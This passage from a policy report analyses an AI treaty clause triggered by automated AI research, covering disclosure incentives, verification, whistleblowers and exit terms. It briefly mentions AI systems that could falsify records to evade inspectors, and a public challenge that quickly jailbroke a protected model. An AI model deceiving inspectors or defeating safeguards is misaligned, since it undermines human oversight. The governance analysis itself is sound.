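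METR's May review also gives a reason not to treat every poor report as concealment. METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the evidence Anthropic presented. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

Despite the redactions, METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions. It also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

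Anthropic had more control over an earlier METR review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that the company could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Still, a Chinese official deciding whether to accept a finding would object that the company could have used its veto. The later arrangement is a better starting point for a treaty because METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had withheld something.

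A rival that watched only public releases would have learned much less. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic had an internal model that seemed more powerful than its best existing one and did not plan to release it. Mowshowitz notes that the scores of public models alone fit a single jump followed by the old rate of progress. Including the internal models makes that explanation hard to sustain. It would be useful to report the date when each new model became available to most of a company's staff, which Brinsa singles out as among the most informative items in METR's assessment.

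This episode is only limited evidence of what a state would do under a treaty. Anthropic voluntarily disclosed the internal model and its own falling confidence, and Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits it for revealing alarming information, presuming it did not silently omit the worst. But Anthropic was not slowing development broadly, and its report did not oblige it to freeze anything, so it gave up very little of G.

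### Governments that report disease outbreaks

Governments face a similar choice when they discover an epidemic. The International Health Regulations require members of the World Health Organization (WHO) to report serious events within 24 hours of detection, as Think Global Health explains. A report can bring medical help, but it can also lead other countries to restrict trade and travel.

In *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks*, Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani (2014) studied what happens when these incentives change. They collected the meningitis reports that 54 African countries made to the WHO between 1966 and 2002. In 1988, vaccination requirements took effect for the Hajj, the pilgrimage to Mecca, which made a reported outbreak more burdensome for the country. In 1996, a new mechanism began to provide vaccines, which made reporting more useful. They estimated how each event affected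 the number of countries reporting cases, using a fixed-effects regression, which accounts for lasting differences between the units it compares.

Reporting fell after the 1988 requirements, especially among countries that had reported relatively few cases between 1966 and 1979. After 1996, it rose among countries that had previously reported none. Laxminarayan and colleagues conclude that in the long term these incentives probably matter more for prompt reporting than help with surveillance does.

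The pattern fits the disclosure model well, but the data cover reports of outbreaks rather than the outbreaks themselves. Vaccinating pilgrims may have prevented some epidemics, and a real increase in disease could explain some of the later rise in reports. The study also ends before the current regulations were adopted in 2005.

A treaty could imitate the vaccine mechanism by rewarding the leader for reporting. With G at 12 and S at 2, a reward worth 5 would reduce what the leader loses by reporting under joint activation from 10 to 5, equal to the expected penalty. The reward could be outside experts and computing power for safety research. It would also make an early announcement more tempting, so the leader should receive it only after a finding that the crossing has occurred.

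*Incentives for reporting infectious disease outbreaks*, a theoretical paper, considers a government that has private but imperfect evidence of an outbreak. It shows that not all sanctions discourage reporting. For example, if other countries restrict trade with a suspected state whether or not it reports, the state can gain less by staying silent. Provisional treaty obligations that start on credible suspicion of a crossing would similarly reduce what a leading state gains by hiding it.

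The current regulations also allow the WHO to publish information about an outbreak without the affected state's consent. *Empowered by Information* (Ge, 2025) argues that this authority makes states more willing to report, especially politically isolated ones. Using the WHO's public outbreak notices as a measure of cooperation, Ge found that reporting increased among states isolated from the United States and its allies. An AI inspectorate with the same authority would make concealment less attractive, but Beijing might notice that these isolated states responded most to the WHO's pressure.

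Publicity can also discourage honest reporting. Catherine Worsnop found that close to a quarter of states imposed trade and travel barriers against the WHO's advice during the 2009 influenza pandemic and the 2014 Ebola outbreak. Her data on Ebola support the argument that formally declaring an international emergency can make such excessive measures worse when states face no penalty for ignoring the advice. After a finding that a state had reached the AI milestone, rivals might similarly go beyond the treaty by tightening export controls or stepping up espionage. A leading state that expected this would have another reason not to report.

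Turkmenistan gave neither international bodies nor its own citizens any information about COVID-19, but states seem more often to report disease late than to say nothing. Delay is also the more plausible temptation for a leader in AI, since a few months could be enough to lock in a larger gap.

The analogy fails in several places, mostly in ways that make AI the harder case. An epidemic harms the country that hides it, whereas automated research may make that country richer and stronger, so an outbreak has almost no equivalent of G. Outbreaks also become known because sick people travel and doctors talk, but an AI system choosing experiments leaves no trace outside the company. Travel restrictions fall on the country that reports, as duties do under individual activation. None of these studies tests a rule under which one country's report restricts every country equally, so joint activation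 might do better than the disease evidence implies.

### Knowing how far a rival has got

Better detection also lets each state see its rival's progress more clearly, which can make a race safer or more dangerous. Suppose a state can finish three months sooner by rushing. Finishing first adds 10 to its payoff, and the extra danger from rushing subtracts 3. Rushing changes who wins only if the rival is less than three months ahead.

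If the state knows only that there is a 20% chance of such a close race, rushing gains it 2 on average and loses it 3, so it never rushes. If it learns its rival's exact position, it rushes in the 20% of cases where the race is close, so the information makes things worse. But if the chance of a close race is 40%, an uninformed state expects to gain 4 and always rushes, while an informed one rushes only 40% of the time.

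This assumes that the first to finish gains everything, that the rival does not change its pace in response, and that the two cannot agree to stop. An effective clause would make the last assumption false. Even a partly effective one could help by reducing what the winner gains.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that choose between racing to superintelligence and a mutual pause. The pause is easier to sustain when the winner would gain a smaller advantage. Moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence also helps, because neither state is sure that it could win by racing. When both are confident that superintelligence can be built and neither considers catastrophe bad enough, the trailing state becomes desperate and the leading state overconfident.

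A finding that one country has automated its AI research would reduce this useful uncertainty. Under individual activation, the follower would learn that such automation is possible while still free to attempt it, whereas joint activation would limit both countries as soon as the finding was made. S and V do not fully capture this advantage of joint activation, which disappears if the follower learns of the crossing from a leak and the parties then spend months arguing over the finding.

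*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster but unsafe kind, with the maximum risk varied across three treatments. Their unsafe choices depended on where they stood in the race, not on the level of risk or their general attitudes to risk. If governments behave the same way, telling a follower that it is far behind could provoke recklessness unless a limit takes effect quickly. However, the experiment put the risk on the individual who took it, whereas an AI catastrophe would threaten everyone.

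Knowing a rival's position is different from knowing whether it has stopped. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), companies profit from better technology and lose when rivals improve theirs, but advancing the frontier raises the chance of a disaster that hits them all. When that danger is high compared with profits, each company wants to stop if and only if its rivals do. If they cannot reliably see who has stopped, the outcome is a war of attrition, in which each company carries on at a cost and waits for the others to give way.

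That result strongly supports inspecting compliance, but it gives less support for publishing detailed comparisons of capability. Inspectors could confirm that both countries had stopped without telling either how many months ahead it was. Keeping the lead secret would be harder before a crossing, because regular reports of each country's acceleration would gradually reveal which was ahead.

### Evaluators and whistleblowers

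At G = 12, the leader reports under joint activation only if the chance of discovery is at least 50%. Suppose evaluators inside the company have a 40% chance of discovering a hidden crossing and foreign intelligence has an independent 10% chance. Together they have a 46% chance, so the leader hides the crossing. Adding whistleblowers with an independent 20% chance raises the total to about 57%, so the leader reports. No plausible combination of these sources would reach the 85% that individual activation requires.

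Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in making any pacing commitment verifiable. They would have ongoing access, report incidents, and examine both a company's finished models and how it trains them. This would be a considerable improvement on METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic, when the company could decline individual requests. With ongoing access, evaluators could notice a change in who makes the research decisions as it happens, instead of reconstructing it afterwards from scores and interviews.

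A treaty would also need to require evaluators to tell the inspectorate when a crossing looked plausible, without asking the company first. The company could still redact material for the public, but not for the inspectors. Evaluators should have to report any request the company refused, because it could otherwise avoid a finding by withholding the few records that would support one.

Whistleblowers are most useful when many people know the secret. If 100 employees knew of a hidden crossing and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 63%. If only ten knew, it would be about 10%. A company that wanted to hide a crossing would therefore restrict knowledge of it, but this might slow the research that made concealment worthwhile. Assuming independence also overstates the chance of a report, since the same threat of dismissal or prosecution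 could silence everyone.

Whistleblower protection would have to cover disclosures to the international inspectorate, which domestic law might otherwise treat as leaks of trade or state secrets. Employees would need a confidential channel, a legal defence and some security against losing their livelihoods. The parties would also have to agree on what a whistleblower may hand over, because evidence of a crossing could contain the methods behind it. Even with the same wording for every party, crossings might be harder to detect in some countries than in others. An engineer in Beijing who contacted foreign inspectors would probably run a greater personal risk than one in San Francisco, and American negotiators would be right to ask for stronger access to Chinese laboratories to compensate.

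None of these chances would stay fixed for long. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) represents a similar contest over secret weapons programmes as

RAI(*t*) = P(*t*) − D(*t*)

where P is a state's ability to evade detection at time *t*, D is the international community's ability to detect it, and RAI is the evader's relative advantage. The uncertainty about this difference grows the further ahead anyone tries to forecast it. A leader whose AI systems can run its research may also be able to use them to falsify records, while inspectors may have similar systems to find the inconsistencies. A treaty that relies on a 57% chance of discovery at signature should therefore require regular trials in which inspectors look for crossings that the companies have deliberately staged and hidden.

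## How the duties end and what happens when an outsider crosses

How the duties end matters more under joint activation because the follower has to stop while it is behind the leader. In the earlier two-state example, a permanent freeze would leave the two states level under individual activation but leave the follower eight units behind under joint activation. A government might accept second place for three years but not for thirty. Before signing, it would want to know what ends the duties and whether its rival could prevent that.

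The leader worries instead that it could still end up slowing down alone if the follower can withdraw while the leader stays bound.

### Who can block release and who can force it

The simplest way to end the duties is to have them expire on a fixed date. No state can block the expiry, and a state that wants the duties to end only has to refuse an extension. The follower knows in advance when the duties will end, but they end on that date even if nobody has learned how to make automated research safe.

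If release needs a joint decision, either state can block it, and it isn't obvious which one would. In the example, automated research would let the leader pull away again once the freeze ended, so the follower might refuse. But if the follower had spent the freeze buying chips, as Gan's model allows, it might be ready to catch up quickly, and the leader would have more reason to refuse.

With a safety condition, whoever judges whether the parties have met it controls when the duties end. If that is an independent panel, neither state has a formal veto, though either could withhold the evidence the panel needs. A state that withdraws releases itself from the duties, whatever the others think.

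| Way out | Can one state block release? | Can one state force release? |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry after a fixed period | No | Yes, by refusing an extension |
| Joint decision | Yes | No |
| Safety condition judged by a panel | Not formally, but it can withhold evidence | No |
| Withdrawal | No | Yes, for itself and perhaps for everyone |

The two published versions of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty differ on how the main rules can be loosened. Scher and colleagues require consensus on the Executive Council, so the United States and China could each block any loosening. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lets a 15-member council change the training limits by majority vote, so eight members could raise them even if the United States and China both objected. Neither government seems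 likely to accept that.

Scher and colleagues also suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions, but leave the details open. The conditions include a years-long record of solving alignment problems, agreement among experts that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a single AI project under global monitoring. These conditions have the advantage of not depending on which country is ahead, but a country that is behind could not use them to estimate when it could resume the restricted work.

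### What older treaties offer

Finke's survey of how comparable agreements end covers the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, the Washington Naval Treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the treaties on the spread and prohibition of nuclear weapons, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris Agreement and the treaties protecting the ozone layer. None sets criteria that would end the treaty entirely once the parties had met them. Their provisions on ending mainly cover a state that wants to leave before the goal is achieved.

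The ban on biological weapons needs no end condition because nobody expects a discovery that makes them safe. Supporters of an AI freeze usually do expect research to make it safe to continue, and the older treaties are little help in deciding when a freeze should end.

Finke proposes four tests for a release condition. It should track the real danger, be verifiable by the parties, preserve their sovereignty, and have a good precedent. Finke gives most weight to the first test and least to the last. A fixed time limit does well on verification and precedent but badly on tracking the danger. Progress in preparedness, meaning safety research and society's ability to cope with advanced AI, tracks the danger best but has little precedent and is harder to verify.

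An experiment that Finke cites shows how hard it is to establish that a safeguard works. Testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened a public challenge, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If the first result had been the condition for release from the duties, the parties would have resumed work relying on a safeguard that was about to fail.

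A rule that releases the parties after a period without serious AI incidents would be easier to check. But a state that wanted to prolong the freeze could stage an incident. A lack of incidents under restrictions is also weak evidence about what would happen without them.

Finke recommends a compromise for a training compute limit agreed between the NATO countries and China. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose release conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it.

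This would suit a follower fairly well because it sets a date. It also lets a state force a resumption by rejecting both the conditions and the extension. If computing power doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, each country would have about a thousand times as much after five years. Companies would probably buy fewer chips during a freeze, but an abrupt expiry could still set off a very fast race. Raising the limit in steps, as Finke prefers, makes more sense than removing it all at once.

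Finke would also let a state withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. This is meant for a case where a country outside the agreement gets enough chips to match the leading parties and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest anyone has built such a data centre is about four months, so a party that gave notice when building began would be free of its duties by the time the data centre was ready. Four months is short compared with the notice periods in other treaties, and it would need to be shorter still if construction sped up.

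Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could build frontier AI, partly because of the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty. That treaty is an odd precedent because it let any signatory end it with two years' notice after an initial term, and Japan did. The State Department's *Statement by the Secretary of State* (1934) records that Japan's notice arrived on December 29, 1934.

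### What international law allows

If a treaty has no exit terms, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) supplies general rules, which Finke quotes. Under Article 54, a treaty can end, or a party can leave, either as the treaty provides or if all the parties consent. Under Article 56, a party may not withdraw from a treaty without exit terms unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw.

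Under Article 62, a state can use a fundamental change of circumstances as grounds for leaving a treaty only if the parties did not foresee the change, the earlier circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the duties still to be performed.

Finke finds it hard to predict which events would qualify under an AI agreement, but suggests that one likely case is an outsider gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the parties. A claim based on an outsider's progress could easily fail, because negotiators would almost certainly have discussed outsiders and could hardly say later that they had not foreseen one. A leader would have an even weaker case if it argued that automated research had changed everything, since the clause was written for that event. States that want a way out in either situation should write it into the treaty.

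These rules establish who is in the right, but they have less effect on what states do. Finke assumes that the parties cannot switch off one another's chips, in which case a state that breaks the agreement mainly harms its own reputation. When North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, many parties refused to recognise the withdrawal, but North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway.

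### When one party leaves

When North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, every other member remained bound, whereas Japan's notice of termination ended the Washington Naval Treaty for all its signatories. Whether an AI clause ends for one state or for all when a state withdraws affects which states would want to leave.

In the two-state example, the follower is eight units behind during a joint freeze. If the follower leaves and the leader stays bound, the follower closes the gap in eight months. If the follower's departure also frees the leader, the gap grows by one unit a month. If the leader leaves instead, its lead grows by two units a month if the follower stays bound and by one if the follower is also freed. Freeing both states when either leaves therefore removes the follower's incentive to leave and halves the leader's.

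Ending the duties for everyone when any party leaves is the better rule for two states, but it makes a large treaty fragile. Suppose each party has an independent 10% chance of leaving in any year. A freeze between two states then has a 35% chance of lasting five years, and a freeze among ten has a chance of about 0.5%. A sensible compromise would be to free everyone only when the departing state is close to the frontier, so that a state like Belgium could leave without ending the freeze for the others.

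A follower should also value the treaty less if it thinks the leader may leave. It would have given up its chance to catch up in exchange for a safety gain that might last only a year or two. A longer notice period helps, since it gives the follower time to prepare and other governments time to persuade the leader to stay.

Scher and colleagues go much further, requiring a state to give 12 months' notice and, before leaving, to hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its chipmaking equipment. A small country might conceivably comply, but the United States or China would have to dismantle a national industry, so in practice they would have little ability to withdraw. Scher and colleagues also mention a stronger option, in which American and Chinese officials install switches that let each country permanently shut down the other's clusters. That would make leaving pointless,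 but it would also give each government a powerful weapon in unrelated disputes.

### "Any party" or "any state"

This report has so far assumed that the state crossing the milestone is a party to the treaty. If an outsider crosses, the effect depends on the clause's wording. An outsider's crossing does not trigger a clause that refers to "any party", so the parties carry on until one of them crosses. They then slow down while the outsider does not.

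If the clause refers to "any state", an outsider that crosses the milestone triggers the parties' duties. If those duties are a freeze, then at the speeds in the two-state example the outsider would advance 12 units in six months while the parties stood still. No government would knowingly accept that. The treaty could instead free the parties when an outsider crosses, but then restraint would end just as the danger became greatest, and three countries would be racing instead of one.

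This problem may not arise for some time. Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States and China both stopped, the next closest country would need a couple of years to catch up. A treaty could perhaps ignore outsiders if its freeze lasted one year, but not if it lasted five.

People and companies can also move to countries outside the agreement. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, warns that parties could secretly send research to such countries and that even a few emigrating experts could greatly strengthen a programme there. An American company might run its automated research from a subsidiary in a country that has not signed. The clause should therefore count work done by or for a party's companies wherever it takes place.

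### The escalator clauses of 1936

After Japan gave notice of withdrawal in 1934, the other naval powers had to plan for a rival outside their agreement. The United States, Britain and France signed the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, usually called the Second London Naval Treaty, on March 25, 1936. It limited battleships to 35,000 tons. Because Japan was not a party and could exceed that limit, the treaty included terms for loosening its limits, which became known as escalator clauses. These clauses reverse joint activation, since one country's conduct releases the others from limits instead of triggering them.

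The clause on guns worked almost automatically. Battleships could carry guns of up to 14 inches, but if any party to the old Washington treaty had not agreed to this by April 1, 1937, the limit would become 16 inches. Britain planned to ask Japan to accept the lower figure and to do nothing that would "bring the whole Treaty system to the ground", according to a State Department telegram. Japan refused on March 27, according to Hansard (1937), the record of British parliamentary debates, and the limit rose to 16 inches. President Roosevelt said that June that he would "deplore" having to fit the larger guns but might have to if other powers would not keep to 14 inches, another State Department telegram shows.

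The treaty let a party resume building the suspended types of cruiser, up to 10,000 tons, if in its own opinion any country's cruiser building materially affected its security. It had to notify the other parties, and all of them could then do the same.

Article 25 governed the size of battleships. If a country outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired a ship above the limits, each party could depart from those limits as far as its security required. It first had to tell the other parties exactly what it intended and why. The parties then had to consult and try to keep the departures small. Three months after the first notice, every party was free to depart from the limits unless they had all agreed otherwise.

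Japan tested this in February 1938, when it declined to give Britain information or assurances about its battleships and rejected talks on new limits, according to Hansard (1938). The three parties suspected that Japan was building ships above 35,000 tons but could not prove it. A French official said his government had been unable to establish this with certainty, according to a State Department telegram. On March 8, the State Department (1938) told its London embassy that there was "no completely convincing evidence" for using Article 25.

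American officials preferred Article 26, which covered other changes of circumstances but allowed only changes to a year's building programme. A further State Department telegram shows that they eventually accepted Article 25 and proposed basing the official explanation on Japan's refusal. The parties had, in effect, treated Japan's silence as evidence about its ships, and they were right. Japan had begun the Yamato, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons, the previous November.

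The United States gave formal notice around the start of April. France would hold back unless another European power went above 35,000 tons, according to the Press Association's *Naval Force*. Washington had at first wanted no new limit, but by May the State Department had instructed its ambassador to offer 45,000 tons or nothing. The three countries signed a protocol for 45,000 tons on June 30. The British minister told Parliament that this was higher than Britain had wanted but the lowest figure they could agree on, and that Britain would stay at 40,000 tons for the time being (Hansard, 1938). Germany signed a similar protocol the same day, and Italy joined that December, according to the treaty record for the *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938).

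The escalator clauses kept a shared limit in place after an outsider had ignored it, which a simple right to withdraw would not have done. But the new limit was the minimum that the most demanding party would accept, because without an agreement there would have been no limit after three months. War broke out in Europe little more than a year later, so nobody learned whether the compromise would have lasted.

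An AI treaty could copy the naval treaty's order of steps, with notice first, then consultation, then only as much loosening of the limits as the outsider's progress requires. It could not copy the timetable, because three months of talks made little difference when a battleship took years to build, but an outsider advancing two units a month would gain six units in that time. The evidence would also be worse, since an outsider would not have to admit inspectors. If refusing to answer questions were enough to loosen the limits, any country that wanted the treaty to fail could loosen them by staying silent.

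Limiting the parties to the outsider's level would stop them from racing past it, but they would still have to advance as fast as it did. The least cautious country in the world would then determine how fast they all moved.

### A company's version

OpenAI adopted a similar provision in April 2025, announced in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI might adjust its own requirements. Before doing so, it would confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". The provision drew criticism at the time (Fortune, 2025). When OpenAI later announced a separate framework for legal requirements, it said the Preparedness Framework was still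 the foundation of how it manages severe risks.

The public acknowledgement and the promise not to add to the overall risk are both worth borrowing for a treaty. But OpenAI alone would judge whether it had met the conditions, while the naval powers at least had to explain themselves to one another before acting. Staying more careful than a careless rival is also a low standard. If every developer adopted it, safeguards could weaken considerably without anyone breaking a promise.

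### Keeping outsiders from crossing

The parties would not need an escalator clause if they could stop outsiders from reaching the milestone. The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes starting with inducements. Countries that join would get access to supervised computing power, technical help and cost-sharing. Those that stayed out would face bans on the sale of their AI services and get no advanced chips. American firms design most of these chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines that TSMC needs. A coalition that included these countries and China could make it extremely hard for anyone else to build a frontier system.

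This is the strongest part of the plan, because it works before a crossing and does not require proof of one. It would not remove the chips that outsiders already own, although those would wear out over time. It also does not suit a treaty between the United States and China alone, because such a treaty would need cooperation from Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea but give them no say.

If denial fails, the draft allows "protective actions". Any party with credible evidence that a country is working towards superintelligence could respond with cyberattacks, chip seizures or, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. In less urgent cases, sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council would come first. The party taking action would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop, and could not use the action to seize territory or change a government.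 Other parties would promise not to retaliate.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such actions are harmful and could escalate. An outsider with nuclear weapons might strike back, and if everyone knows that, the threat of a strike may not deter it. The promise not to retaliate would bind only the parties, which would not include the country under attack. The draft invokes the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but many governments would deny that this right covers a strike on a data centre before any attack has taken place.

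The treaty also does little to prevent a mistake. A single party may act on its own reading of the evidence, and the Executive Council reviews the action afterwards. If the Council decides by consensus, as it does on inspections and amendments, the United States or China could block any criticism of its own strike. A party might launch a strike on evidence no better than what the naval powers had in 1938, when they used it only to raise a tonnage limit.

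The record of coercion is mixed at best. The MIRI Technical Governance Team presents North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can deal with countries that pursue forbidden technology, but Scher and colleagues concede that sanctions did not stop North Korea. They would answer that the danger from superintelligence justifies greater force. That argument is much weaker for a milestone in research automation. A country might cross it years before it could build superintelligence, and the treaty's own parties could cross it without being bombed.
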